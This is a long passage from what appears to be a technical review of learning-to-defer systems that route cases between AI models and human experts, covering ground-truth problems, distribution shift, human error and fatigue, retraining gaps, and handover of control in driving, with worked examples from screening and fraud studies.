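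If the lender breaks even at 50%, the range of 36% to 76% includes both profit and loss, so it doesn't settle whether the machine should approve this group. Using only the simple estimate of 60%, the machine would approve everyone in it. An earlier rule that Li and colleagues describe would hand these applicants to the officer. Their own method hands cases over with a probability based on how much the possible outcomes of each action overlap.

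Li and colleagues' method did better than earlier ones on synthetic and partly synthetic data. But a designer can't determine the right value of *Λ* from the records, which don't contain the hidden facts, and has to judge how much the officer might have known. The overlap also measures only what the machine can't determine, and the officer may do no better on those cases.

### Proxies for the real aim

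The answer recorded as correct may be a proxy for what the organisation cares about. Cancer screening programmes exist to save lives, but most studies count cancers found, because a difference in deaths takes much longer to appear.

The German study found one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI than without. About 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that in some women would never have caused harm. The other 0.4 was invasive cancer, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.0. A router trained to find as many cancers as possible would count both kinds equally.

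Gommers and colleagues used a measure closer to the aim, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or, after a woman's last round, within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ranged from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

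A designer can weight outcomes by how much they matter, for example by counting a missed invasive cancer as several times worse than a missed growth in the ducts. The quality of the result depends on those weights, and somebody has to choose them before the data show which cancers would have been fatal.

### Expert consensus as the correct answer

When no test can settle a case, researchers often use the majority view of several experts as the ground truth. This favours those experts if the router also compares their accuracy with the machine's.

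Suppose three doctors answer yes-or-no questions, and their majority answer is used as ground truth. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A doctor disagrees with the majority only when the other two both disagree with her, which happens in 16% of cases, so she scores 84%. A machine that is also right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes matches the majority in only 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of cases. The doctor appears ten points better than an equally accurate machine because her own answer counts toward the majority. The machine would have to be right about 93% of the time to match her score.

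Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on the records of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers diagnosed as a result of the screening visit. The readers' joint decision scores 100% on that measure because their recalls led to those diagnoses. They also counted cancers that appeared within 39 months.

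| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening visit | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screening visits | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next visit | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

With the longer follow-up, the AI's sensitivity fell to 54.1% but was now significantly higher than that of the readers' joint decision. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the first visit, so neither figure measures skill alone.

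Researchers still use the narrower ground truth, which includes only the cancers that radiologists found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal that would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of cancers found at screening. The 2.7% leaves out any cancer that the AI caught and the radiologists didn't.

One remedy is to take the correct answers from people the router won't be scoring. Jain and colleagues did this by having trained fact-checkers set the standard for both the AI and the paid volunteers. This approach assumes that the fact-checkers don't make the same mistakes as the volunteers, since a mistake made by both groups would count as a correct answer.

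### Answers that arrive years late

Follow-up gives better ground truth than consensus, but it takes time. The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026. Kelly and colleagues' retrospective data came from women screened in 2015 and 2016. England has begun a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If its researchers follow the last women for 39 months, follow-up will be complete in about 2033.

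The machine may have changed several times by the time the ground truth arrives. A developer who replaces a model after a year can either check the new one on old mammograms or wait three years to check it on new ones.

Researchers can monitor a measure that is available before the ground truth, such as the share of women the AI would recall. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

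This assumes that a change in the recall rate reflects a change in the AI, but it could also reflect a change in the women being screened. There were too few cancers to settle the question quickly, since screening found them in only 73 of the 9,266 women. If the AI missed 9% of these, that would be six or seven cancers over the whole trial period, so even a doubling of that rate would be hard to tell from chance in any single week.

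### Correct answers that have gone out of date

Distribution shift is a change in the cases or the people after the router was trained. The old records then describe conditions that no longer hold, even if they were accurate.

In the earlier clinic example, the router sends photographs of kind B to the doctor and the rest to the network. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, and the network's accuracy on kind A falls from 98% to 85% while the doctor's stays at 90%. The router still sends kind A to the network, because the network was more accurate on it in the records from the old camera. The team's accuracy falls from 86.6% to 80.1%. Sending kind A to the doctor as well would raise it to 82.6%, but nobody will know that until the clinic has enough correct answers for photographs from the new camera.

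New equipment did matter in Kelly and colleagues' data. The AI recommended recalling 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, and 6.3% for an older model. But in the London trial, its AUROC for separating cancers from normal breasts was 0.98 in both periods. It still ranked cases as well as before and only its threshold was wrong, so a small amount of recent data could correct it.

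CoDoC also benefits from having little to relearn. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a model trained mainly on UK and earlier US mammograms at a new US screening centre, where it performed worse. They refitted only the router, using 8,783 local cases with known outcomes. The combined system was then 6.9 percentage points more sensitive than the centre's radiologists, with no significant loss of specificity, and needed 55% fewer human readings. They report that it still beat both the model and the radiologists when the router was refitted on only 40 local cases. But refitting relied on known outcomes from the new centre, and a centre that has just opened has none.

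A system that gets no new correct answers can still look for unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues add a detector that finds cases unlike the training data and sends them to a person, assuming that people adapt better to new situations. This is plausible for a loan officer assessing an unusual business, but a radiologist, like the model, may struggle with images from a camera they have never used.

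Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral rule will stay reliable when conditions keep changing. They studied fraud detection, where criminals change their methods once the old ones stop working. Their two systems choose which deferral policy to apply by estimating epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having seen too few similar cases and that more data can reduce. In tests on fraud detection, both systems performed better than the leading earlier methods and were better calibrated. They also allow for unequal costs of error, few recorded human decisions and limited staff.

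This approach works only if the change is visible in the inputs. If fraudsters start using an unfamiliar type of payment, epistemic uncertainty should rise. If they start making payments that look just like an honest customer's, the system will be confident because it has seen thousands of similar cases, even though the old correct answers no longer apply.

### Attacks on the router

Fraudsters may also learn how the router works and alter a case so that it goes to the weaker decision-maker. If the fraud team would catch a payment but the machine wouldn't, the fraudster only has to make the payment look routine enough for the router to send it to the machine.

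A cruder attack is to overload the human experts. Suppose the team can review 500 payments a day and the router normally sends 400. If a criminal submits 600 odd-looking but harmless payments, the total rises to 1,000 and half of them get no review. If the team chooses which to review at random, each fraudulent payment the router correctly flagged has a 50% chance of going through.

Montreuil's thesis develops a common framework for attacking and defending routers, which aims to keep their choice of decision-maker as good as possible under attack. Defences of this kind assume a limit on how much the attacker can change a case. They don't stop someone from falsifying the answers used to train the next version of the router, for example by reporting genuine payments as fraud.

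### Whether trust-gated control avoids the problem

Control based on operator trust seems to need no ground truth, so a clinic could use it from the first day, three years before the outcomes of its first mammograms are complete.

Several of the schemes do need to measure performance, though, including Saeidi and Wang's controller and Williams, Chapman and colleagues' model. This is easy when a robot is following a path, because its distance from the path is always available. In breast screening, measuring performance would depend on the same follow-up that a competence router needs.

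A system that relies only on the operator's ratings avoids the measurements, but the operator still has to base her trust on some evidence. A radiologist usually learns within weeks that a recall was a false alarm, because further tests find nothing. She may not learn for years that the AI passed a mammogram with a cancer on it. Her ratings would be available immediately, but they would reflect the AI's false alarms much more than its misses, so an AI that misses cancers could keep her trust.

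## Estimating human error, and how routing changes it

A competence router compares the machine's chance of being right with the person's, which is much harder to estimate. A hospital can run its AI on 10,000 old mammograms overnight, but a radiologist can't read that many in a night. Her accuracy may also change once a router starts choosing her cases.

### What a human-error model predicts

A human-error model estimates, separately for each person, the chance that she will be right on a given case. This is the *q*(*x*) of the comparative rule. The model doesn't have to predict her answer. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) points out that a person may use information the model lacks, in which case the model can't reproduce her answers. It can still learn from the recorded features which kinds of case she tends to get right.

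A router that uses the average accuracy of several people can send cases to someone less accurate than the machine. Suppose two doctors split the photographs of kind B equally, and the network is right on 80% of them. One doctor is right on 96% and the other on 74%, so their average is 85%, and a router that uses the average sends kind B to whichever doctor is on duty. Compared with using the network, accuracy rises 16 points on the first doctor's shifts and falls 6 points on the second's, for an average gain of 5 points. A router with a separate estimate for each doctor would send the second doctor's share to the network, and the average gain would be 8 points.

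### How many scored answers it takes

Suppose the clinic doesn't yet know how accurate a doctor is on kind B and wants evidence that she beats the network. Her true accuracy is 88%. The network's 80% is already known, because the clinic has run it on thousands of old photographs. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number of scored answers needed is about

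*n* = { [1.96 · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) }²,

where *p*₀ is the network's accuracy and *p*₁ is hers. With 0.80 and 0.88, *n* is about 175. Kind B makes up a fifth of all photographs, so she has to grade about 875 unselected ones to supply 175 of that kind. Ten doctors would need to grade 8,750 between them.

The same calculation for the clinic's other kinds of photograph gives very different numbers.

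| Kind | Network | Doctor | Scored answers of this kind | Photographs she must grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | 44 | 88 |
| B | 80% | 88% | 175 | 875 |
| C | 55% | 50% | 780 | 3,900 |
| D | 90% | 60% | 12 | 120 |

Kind C needs the most answers, but the clinic can tolerate being unsure about it because sending a photograph the wrong way loses only five points.

The router may also not need all 175 answers for kind B, because it only has to determine whether the doctor's accuracy is above or below 80%. With 50 scored answers, which take about 250 photographs to collect, the doctor's record would be above 80% about 93% of the time. Rare conditions require many more cases. In the UK mammograms used to test CoDoC, 1.6% of women developed cancer, so collecting 175 answers on women with cancer would take about 11,000 mammograms per radiologist.

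Asking people how accurate they are would be cheaper, but Fügener and colleagues' participants were poor judges of that.

### Getting by with fewer answers

Many methods for routing among several people require everyone's answer to every training case, but in fraud teams usually only one analyst reviews each alert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trained on one answer per case. Their human-error model predicts whether an analyst will be right from the features of the case and the analyst's identity. Since one model covers the whole team, data on one analyst's mistakes can improve its estimates for the others.

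They tested it on applications to open bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts who had each given about 2,900 answers. The cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average, close to the gap between their method and one that trains a separate model for each analyst. Their method did better than that one in five of six settings and tied in the sixth.

However, in the two settings that counted a missed fraud as about 88 times as bad as a false alarm, the model did worse than chance at telling the analysts' right answers from their wrong ones. In one setting, it did no better than assigning alerts at random. In the other, it still beat random assignment, probably because it could choose which alerts to leave to the classifier. So 2,900 answers per person didn't guarantee a usable estimate, even for simulated analysts whose errors followed a fixed formula.

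Another approach is to group people who make similar mistakes. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) did this with people who had labelled small photographs in ten classes. A new user labels 200 images with known answers, and the system assigns them to the group whose errors are most similar and uses a model trained for that group. Accuracy was 83.6% for the users alone, 91.8% with one model for everybody, and 98.9% with the group models. All 80 test users did better with the group models than alone, while 11 of them had not improved with the single model.

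In that system, the user answers every image and the model may change the answer, so no cases are routed. The researchers also simulated the test users' answers from real people's error rates. The gain is weak evidence of the users' contribution, because a separate breakdown in the paper, which doesn't fully match the headline figures, puts the classifier alone at about 99%. Requiring 200 labels from each new user is modest for everyday images but a lot to ask of a specialist.

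Other routers can handle people who weren't in the training data. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a router on many experts, so that it learns to adjust to a new person from a small set of their past answers. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) describes a router that represents a person by estimated skill on each class, and reports up to a 28% relative improvement over earlier methods on unseen experts in medical imaging.

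The results vary with the data. On images labelled by simulated users who were 88.0% accurate alone, Pitawela and colleagues found that Tailor and colleagues' method reached 94.7% accuracy and the expert-agnostic one only 82.0%. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* identifies a likely weakness in such methods, which can perform poorly when a newcomer's skills differ from those of the training experts. If those experts were all good at the same diseases, a router may learn to defer to people on those diseases regardless of a newcomer's own answers.

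A clinic can also route cases without modelling people closely. The conformal method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* needed up to 91.3% fewer expert answers than learned routers for similar or better accuracy, though its decisions to hand over cases don't account for how well people will do on them. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead fills in a person's missing answers by predicting, from a few examples, which cases she would get right.

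A company with no scored answers might treat its employees' majority view as correct. Keswani and colleagues show how this can make a bias persist. Suppose 70% of the employees judge applicants from group 1 perfectly and guess on group 0, while the other 30% do the reverse. Choosing an employee at random gives 85% accuracy on group 1 and 65% on group 0, and training on the system's own answers doesn't shrink that gap. Keswani and colleagues propose starting from prior knowledge, such as each employee's background, about which employees are suited to judging which applicants.

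### How many cases a person can take

When each analyst can review only so many cases, sending each case as it arrives to the most accurate person available can leave the team less accurate than it could be. Suppose a senior and a junior analyst can each review 100 of the day's 200 alerts. On the 100 routine alerts, the senior is right 95% of the time and the junior 90%. On the 100 tricky ones, the senior is right 90% of the time and the junior 60%. If the routine alerts arrive first, they all go to the senior, the junior gets the tricky ones, and the team is right on 155 alerts. If the junior takes the routine alerts and the senior takes the tricky ones, the team is right on 180.

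Alves and colleagues therefore assign cases in batches, using a solver to find the assignment with the highest expected number of right answers within each person's limit. The limits are applied only when the system runs, so it needs no retraining when an analyst takes a day off. A cost per look, like the one the clinic used for kind B, discourages handovers but can't guarantee that the staff working on a given day can handle the alerts they receive.

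A limit on human review also has to be set in time rather than cases per day, because routing removes the quick cases first. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a router for photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where most pictures contain no animal. The router would cut human review from 109,000 images a month to about 1,000. They estimated that this would reduce the work from 302 hours to 3, but the 302 assumes ten seconds for every image. They also estimated that an easy image takes one second, so reviewing everything would take about 33 hours.

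### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of private information. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

A router that has only the formula's inputs can't identify that evening. It can only learn how often the person beats the formula on evenings that have the same recorded inputs. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go to the cinema and is right on 90% of ordinary evenings, while his friend is right on 80%. Let *b* be the share of evenings on which some unrecorded obstacle keeps him at home. The friend always knows about the obstacle, so she is right on 0.8 + 0.2*b* of all evenings and the formula on 0.9(1 − *b*). The router should ask the friend only if *b* is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

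If obstacles are that common, past answers show the friend's advantage and the router assigns her every such evening, including the ordinary ones, on which she does worse than the formula. If they occur on one evening in a hundred, she is right 80.2% of the time, against 89.1% for the formula. The router then leaves every evening to the formula, which is the best policy with those records even though the formula is wrong each time he breaks his leg.

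Past answers can also mislead if the person gave them with different private information than she will have on the job. An ophthalmologist who graded old photographs for a research project had no patient in the room, so her record understates how well she can do in the clinic. If her information changes, for instance because she starts receiving different notes, her record won't reflect the effect until she has answered cases with the new information.

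The clinic could let her claim any case about which she knows something extra. But she has to look at a case to claim it, and people can treat too many cases as exceptions. In four of the seven clinical studies described earlier, clinicians who overruled the machine were wrong more often than right. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, prefer to let the person choose, partly because she may have information the AI lacks, and to train her with selected examples of where the AI fails. About half of the participants they trained worked out where the AI made errors, and those participants' results improved. A simpler option is to add the missing fact to the record as a field the router can use.

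### Telling people that the machine deferred

Knowing that the machine has handed over a case can change how well people do on it. Bondi and colleagues chose 80 of the Serengeti images on which their router would defer, with the machine right on exactly half, and asked 198 people whether each contained an animal. Each image came with one of four messages, in random order.

People were right on 58.4% of the images when they saw no message and on 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred, a significant difference. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. On images the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% with the other messages. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in fact-checking.

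Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew an image had been deferred expected it to be hard and concentrated more, but they didn't measure concentration or time taken. The effect may also depend on the set-up, since each person saw a mix of labelled and unlabelled images. In a working system, a person would receive only deferred cases, so the label would add no information after the first day. Hemmer and colleagues, who told one group about the router at the start, found a difference of less than a point. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to other data and other users.

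Unlike most of the effects below, this one was measured under routing. Retraining would correct for it if the new answers came from people who received the message the system will use.

Their figures also show that past accuracy records can be far from accuracy on the job. The volunteers whose labels the researchers used to design the router had been right on 96.1% of all images. On the deferred images, the AI was right 57.7% of the time, and the participants' accuracy was about 60% after adjusting their results to match the mix of those images. Deferring therefore gained around two points on 1% of the images. Part of the drop from 96.1% comes from the change of people, because the participants, unlike the volunteers, were newcomers.

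### Accuracy that changes during the day

People's accuracy also drifts while they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms as usual, without a router. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

The researchers' own router keeps a memory of the session, including whether the person was right on the latest cases it handed over. It hands over fewer cases when the person's accuracy drops. In simulations based on three image labellers whose accuracy had drifted, it beat a fixed router by 0.9 to 3.3 points. When the researchers replayed the same people's real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the last could be due to chance. But they had derived the accuracy curves used in training from those same answers, so the replay measures the benefit of tracking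 only when a person's pattern repeats exactly. In the simulations, withholding all feedback on whether answers were right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from what the router had learned about how accuracy changes over a session.

That router treats drift as something that happens to the person at a certain time. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) have it depend on how many cases the router has given her, so that each handover makes the later ones a little less accurate. After a short warm-up, accuracy follows

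*w*(*n*) = *w*₀ + (*w*₁ − *w*₀) / (1 + e^{*k*(*n* − *m*)}),

where *n* is the number of cases she has handled, *w*₁ her peak, *w*₀ her floor, *m* the point halfway down and *k* the steepness of the fall. One of their example curves, over a session of 200 cases, has a peak of 95%, a floor of 50%, *m* = 100 and *k* = 0.09. She is right 94.5% of the time after 50 cases, 72.5% after 100 and about 50% after 150. Their image classifier was right about 65% of the time on one dataset, and she drops below that after about 108 cases.

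A router that ignores fatigue might fill those 108 cases with images the machine could have handled. Zhang and colleagues' router plans ahead and saves her for the cases where she helps most. It beat four existing methods at every handover rate. However, the test used fatigue curves from psychological models, with no recovery during a session, and did not include answers from real people. If real fatigue follows a similar curve, a router can correct for it by counting cases, but the clinic would first have to measure the curve for its own staff.

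### Only the hard cases

A router leaves the easy photographs to the network, so the doctor gets the hard ones. The two fatigue models don't account for this, since both make accuracy depend on time or workload and treat hard and easy cases as equally tiring. Mou and colleagues note that real fatigue may depend on difficulty.

Researchers have measured human performance under routing only in short sessions. Hemmer and colleagues' experiment lasted about ten minutes and used images that people found easier than randomly chosen ones. Bondi and colleagues' participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on images that were hard for people too, but the experiment had no comparison group with easy images mixed in. Neither experiment can show how eight hours of hard cases affects a specialist. The concern about fatigue is an inference from ordinary work, and her performance could get better or worse, because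 she would also have far fewer cases to read.

Retraining on the operator's answers to the cases routed to her would capture any loss of accuracy, and the router would then send her fewer cases. If the cause is the monotony of hard cases, mixing in some easy ones might restore her accuracy, but retraining alone wouldn't reveal that.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for a target among clutter missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The experiment did not involve a router, so applying the result to routing is an inference.

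Routing can make targets more or less common among the cases people review, depending on which cases the machine keeps. In the Serengeti data, about 30% of all images contained an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred images. By this evidence, people should miss fewer targets when targets are more common, though they may raise more false alarms. The opposite happens if the machine handles the obvious positives itself. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 100 frauds and the machine blocks 90 of the frauds automatically. Analysts then review 910 alerts containing 10 frauds, so the share of frauds falls from 10% to about 1%.

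A human-error model trained before routing would not reflect the change, whether error rose or fell. Retraining would correct the estimate only to the extent that missed frauds are eventually discovered. It would then move work to the machine without making the analysts more alert. Adding known past frauds to the queue unannounced could help more, because it makes frauds less rare and provides analyst answers that can be scored.

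### Lost skill and reduced effort

A doctor who stops grading a certain kind of photograph may get worse at it. The best-known recent evidence is an observational study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI assistance for some patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the centres could explain part of that fall.

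AI assistance may also make it harder to learn new skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

In both studies people worked with AI help, and neither study used a router. Routing could harm a person's skill less on the cases she still receives, since she decides them alone, and more on the cases she never gets. At the clinic, the doctor's 90% accuracy on kind A was measured when she graded everything. Suppose the new camera cuts the network's accuracy on kind A to 85%, as in the earlier example, and the clinic sends those photographs to her instead. If a year without them has cut her accuracy to 82%, the switch makes results worse. Retraining on recent answers would prevent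 that mistake by leaving kind A with the network. But it wouldn't restore her skill, and each case it moves to the network would further reduce her practice.

People may also try less hard, but the evidence for this comes from AI advice and may not apply to routing. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with an AI recommendation for each one. Those who had the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those who had a worse one. A person who receives a deferred case without the machine's answer has no recommendation to copy, and the improvement in Bondi and colleagues' experiment suggests that they may even try harder.

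If effort did fall, retraining would treat the lower accuracy as lower ability. The router would then move cases to the machine when changing pay or feedback might have worked better. For example, Jain and colleagues' bonus helped unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Their raters also seem to have improved with practice, which a router trained on the early rounds would not have accounted for.

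### Retraining on the answers that routing leaves

Each of these corrections needs new human answers, and routing determines which cases humans answer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that this prevents learning-to-defer systems from updating. Before routing, the doctor's answers cover all photographs, but afterwards they cover only those the router sends her. Using these answers to predict how she would judge the other photographs fails if the two sets of photographs differ, and the router is designed to make them differ.

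Because of this gap, a temporary drop in accuracy can change the routing permanently. Suppose the doctor is ill for a month and her accuracy on kind B falls to 75%. The router stops sending her kind B, which is right at the time. She recovers, but the router gets no new answers from her on kind B, so its estimate stays at 75% and the network keeps classifying those photographs. Mou and colleagues raise this problem for their own router and suggest occasionally sending the person a case to check their accuracy.

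The clinic could give her a random 5% of all photographs, regardless of what the router recommends. Alves and colleagues propose something similar, partly for fairness, because an excellent analyst who gets all the hardest cases will look worse in performance reviews. If her answers on the random 5% were final, the clinic's accuracy would fall from 86.6% to 86.2%. If the clinic only recorded her answers and acted on the routed ones, accuracy would stay at 86.6% and the clinic would lose only her time. With 1,000 photographs a day, the random sample would include 10 of kind C, so collecting the 780 answers in the table above would take 78 days.

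This kind of checking also has a theoretical minimum. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, an efficient learner must keep collecting human answers even at confidence levels where the machine should keep the case, and the number of answers it needs grows with the logarithm of the total caseload. Going from 10,000 cases to a million therefore raises the minimum by only 50%. This assumes that people's accuracy stays the same. If it can change at any time, old checks go out of date and the clinic has to keep checking at a steady rate.

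Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study routing when the pool of people changes while the system runs. They prove that the extra loss from learning on the job grows at most in proportion to *T*^{2/3}, where *T* is the number of cases. Eight times as many cases raise this bound fourfold, so the bound on extra loss per case halves. The bound also grows with the number of experts, so the system learns more slowly with a large and changing staff. *When More Experts Hurt* reports that, in training on a fixed set of cases, the classifier itself learns less well when there are several people to choose from, because the system must also work out whom to trust.

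## Routing when control is continuous, as in driving and teleoperation

In driving and in teleoperation, which means steering a robot from a distance, whoever is in control affects the situations that come next. Grading photographs of eyes is different, because a photograph is the same whether the doctor or the network grades it, and the grade has no effect on the next photograph. Driving also isn't divided into separate cases, so the designer of a router has to decide where one stretch ends and the next begins.

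A designer can make each case cover a long stretch of control. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes a system that chooses before each episode (one complete attempt at a task) whether to ask a human for a demonstration or give control to one of several autonomous controllers. But one journey may include both clear road and fog, and the better driver may differ between them. If the designer makes each case one second long, the system can react to the fog, but its decisions then depend on one another.

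The maze game of Li and colleagues, in which only one figure moves per turn, is a simple example of this dependence. If both figures start five steps from the exit, giving every turn to one figure finishes the maze in five turns, while alternating takes nine. Neither figure is the better choice on the first turn, and the value of moving one depends on which figure gets the later turns.

When a human and a machine hand over control of a car, the one taking over starts from the position the other has left. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car that has to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before pulling out, the car can stop and wait for a human's approval. Once it is in the lane, stopping to wait is no longer safe, and a vehicle behind may have filled the space it left. A person who would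 have handled the whole manoeuvre better than the machine may do worse if she takes over halfway through.

Taking over also takes time, because a driver who has been reading messages has to look up, find the other cars and judge her speed before she can steer well. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) therefore includes a model of the operator's attention, in which she may be able to take control only when she knows the system's state and isn't busy with another task.

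Driving also has no correct answer for each second. A crash may result from a lane change ten seconds earlier, when the other controller was in charge. Designers therefore score whole runs by collisions, time or total cost, which makes it harder to tell how much each controller contributed.

### Comparing futures

The deferral rule for a single case compares each party's chance of being right. For continuous control, the comparison is between expected future results, and the system should hand control from the machine to the human when

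*Q*(*s*, machine) − *Q*(*s*, human) > *c*.

Here *s* is the current situation, *c* is the cost of the handover, and *Q*(*s*, *d*) is the expected cost from now on, including any later handovers, if *d* takes control now and the system chooses well afterwards. If every case ended after one answer, *Q* would be the chance of an error, and the rule would be Mozannar and Sontag's with an added cost for the human's time.

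Suppose that in fog the machine makes 0.2 errors a minute and the human makes 0.1. Handing control to the human adds 0.15 expected errors while she gets her bearings, and handing it back adds another 0.15. If the fog lasts *t* minutes, leaving the machine in control results in 0.2*t* expected errors, while handing over and back results in 0.1*t* + 0.3. Handing over therefore reduces expected errors only if the fog lasts longer than three minutes.

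A router that compared human and machine error rates minute by minute would hand over control at the start and end of every patch of fog. On a road with five separate one-minute patches, it would make ten handovers, adding 1.5 expected errors to prevent 0.5.

Because handovers add errors, the right driver also depends on who is already driving. Suppose that on clear road the machine makes 0.05 errors a minute and the human still makes 0.1. If the human is driving and there is more fog ahead, letting the machine drive the clear stretch avoids 0.05 errors a minute, but the two handovers add 0.3 errors. The human should therefore keep driving unless the clear stretch lasts more than six minutes. If the machine is already driving when the stretch begins, it should continue.

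Suppose fog has a 70% chance of lasting one minute and a 30% chance of lasting ten, for an average of 3.7 minutes. Handing over at once leads to 0.67 expected errors, compared with 0.74 for never handing over. Waiting one minute, and handing over only if the fog is still there, lowers this to 0.56. Waiting is better, even though it leaves the worse driver in control for a minute, because by then it is clear whether a handover is worthwhile.

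### Learning when to switch

The fog example assumes that the system knows all of these rates. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, designed an algorithm that learns who should be in control without knowing at the start how either party drives or how the road behaves. It tries to minimise

Σₜ [ *c*′(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *c*_c(*d*ₜ) + *c*ₓ(*d*ₜ, *d*ₜ₋₁) ],

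where *c*′ is the cost of taking action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, *c*_c is the cost of having *d*ₜ in control, and *c*ₓ is the cost of switching from the previous controller. The designer sets all three costs. What the algorithm has to learn is how each driver acts in a given situation and what situation follows each action. For these it keeps a range of plausible values, and it plans each episode as if the most favourable ones were true. This leads it to try drivers it knows little about, and the ranges narrow as it collects data.

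The researchers tested it on a simulated three-lane road, where the car always moves forward and the driver can only steer left, right or straight. The penalty is 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. They had trained the machine on roads that started with no traffic. A formula stood in for the human driver. It estimates the penalty for each of the three squares ahead, with a random error, and picks the square with the lowest estimate. The machine was close to perfect in light traffic, but the formula did better in heavy traffic.

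In later episodes, the algorithm used the machine in light traffic and switched to the simulated human as traffic increased. It did so more often when human control and switching carried no penalty. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also proved a limit on the total extra penalty compared with the best possible switching policy. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it doubles when there is four times as much driving.

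The algorithm did about as well as a standard learning method with a single driver, but much better with ten simulated drivers on similar roads, because it could pool what it learned about the roads while learning separately about each driver.

These results don't establish that the algorithm would work with real people. The simulated driver needs no time to reorient herself after a switch and drives the same way as before it. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues point out that people often drive differently after a switch, and they recommend tests on a real semi-autonomous car. A designer would also have to measure figures such as the 0.15 errors per handover in the fog example, because the algorithm can't discover them.

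Zhang and colleagues' fatigue-aware router also makes a sequence of linked decisions, but each case is a separate image. It worked on experts whose fatigue patterns did not appear in its training.

### Learning from approvals and overrides

Basich and colleagues' system can hand an action to the human, ask for approval before acting, act while a human watches, or act alone. It plans the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for each kind of human help. It learns from experience how often the human will approve or override each action. It needs a human's permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current rules forbid.

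In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and did 41.7% alone. By the 150th trip, after about 275 pieces of feedback in total, it did 87.5% alone and left 12.5% to the human. The researchers also simulated the overtaking car. Neither model includes the transfer of control, which the researchers say could take an indefinite amount of time.

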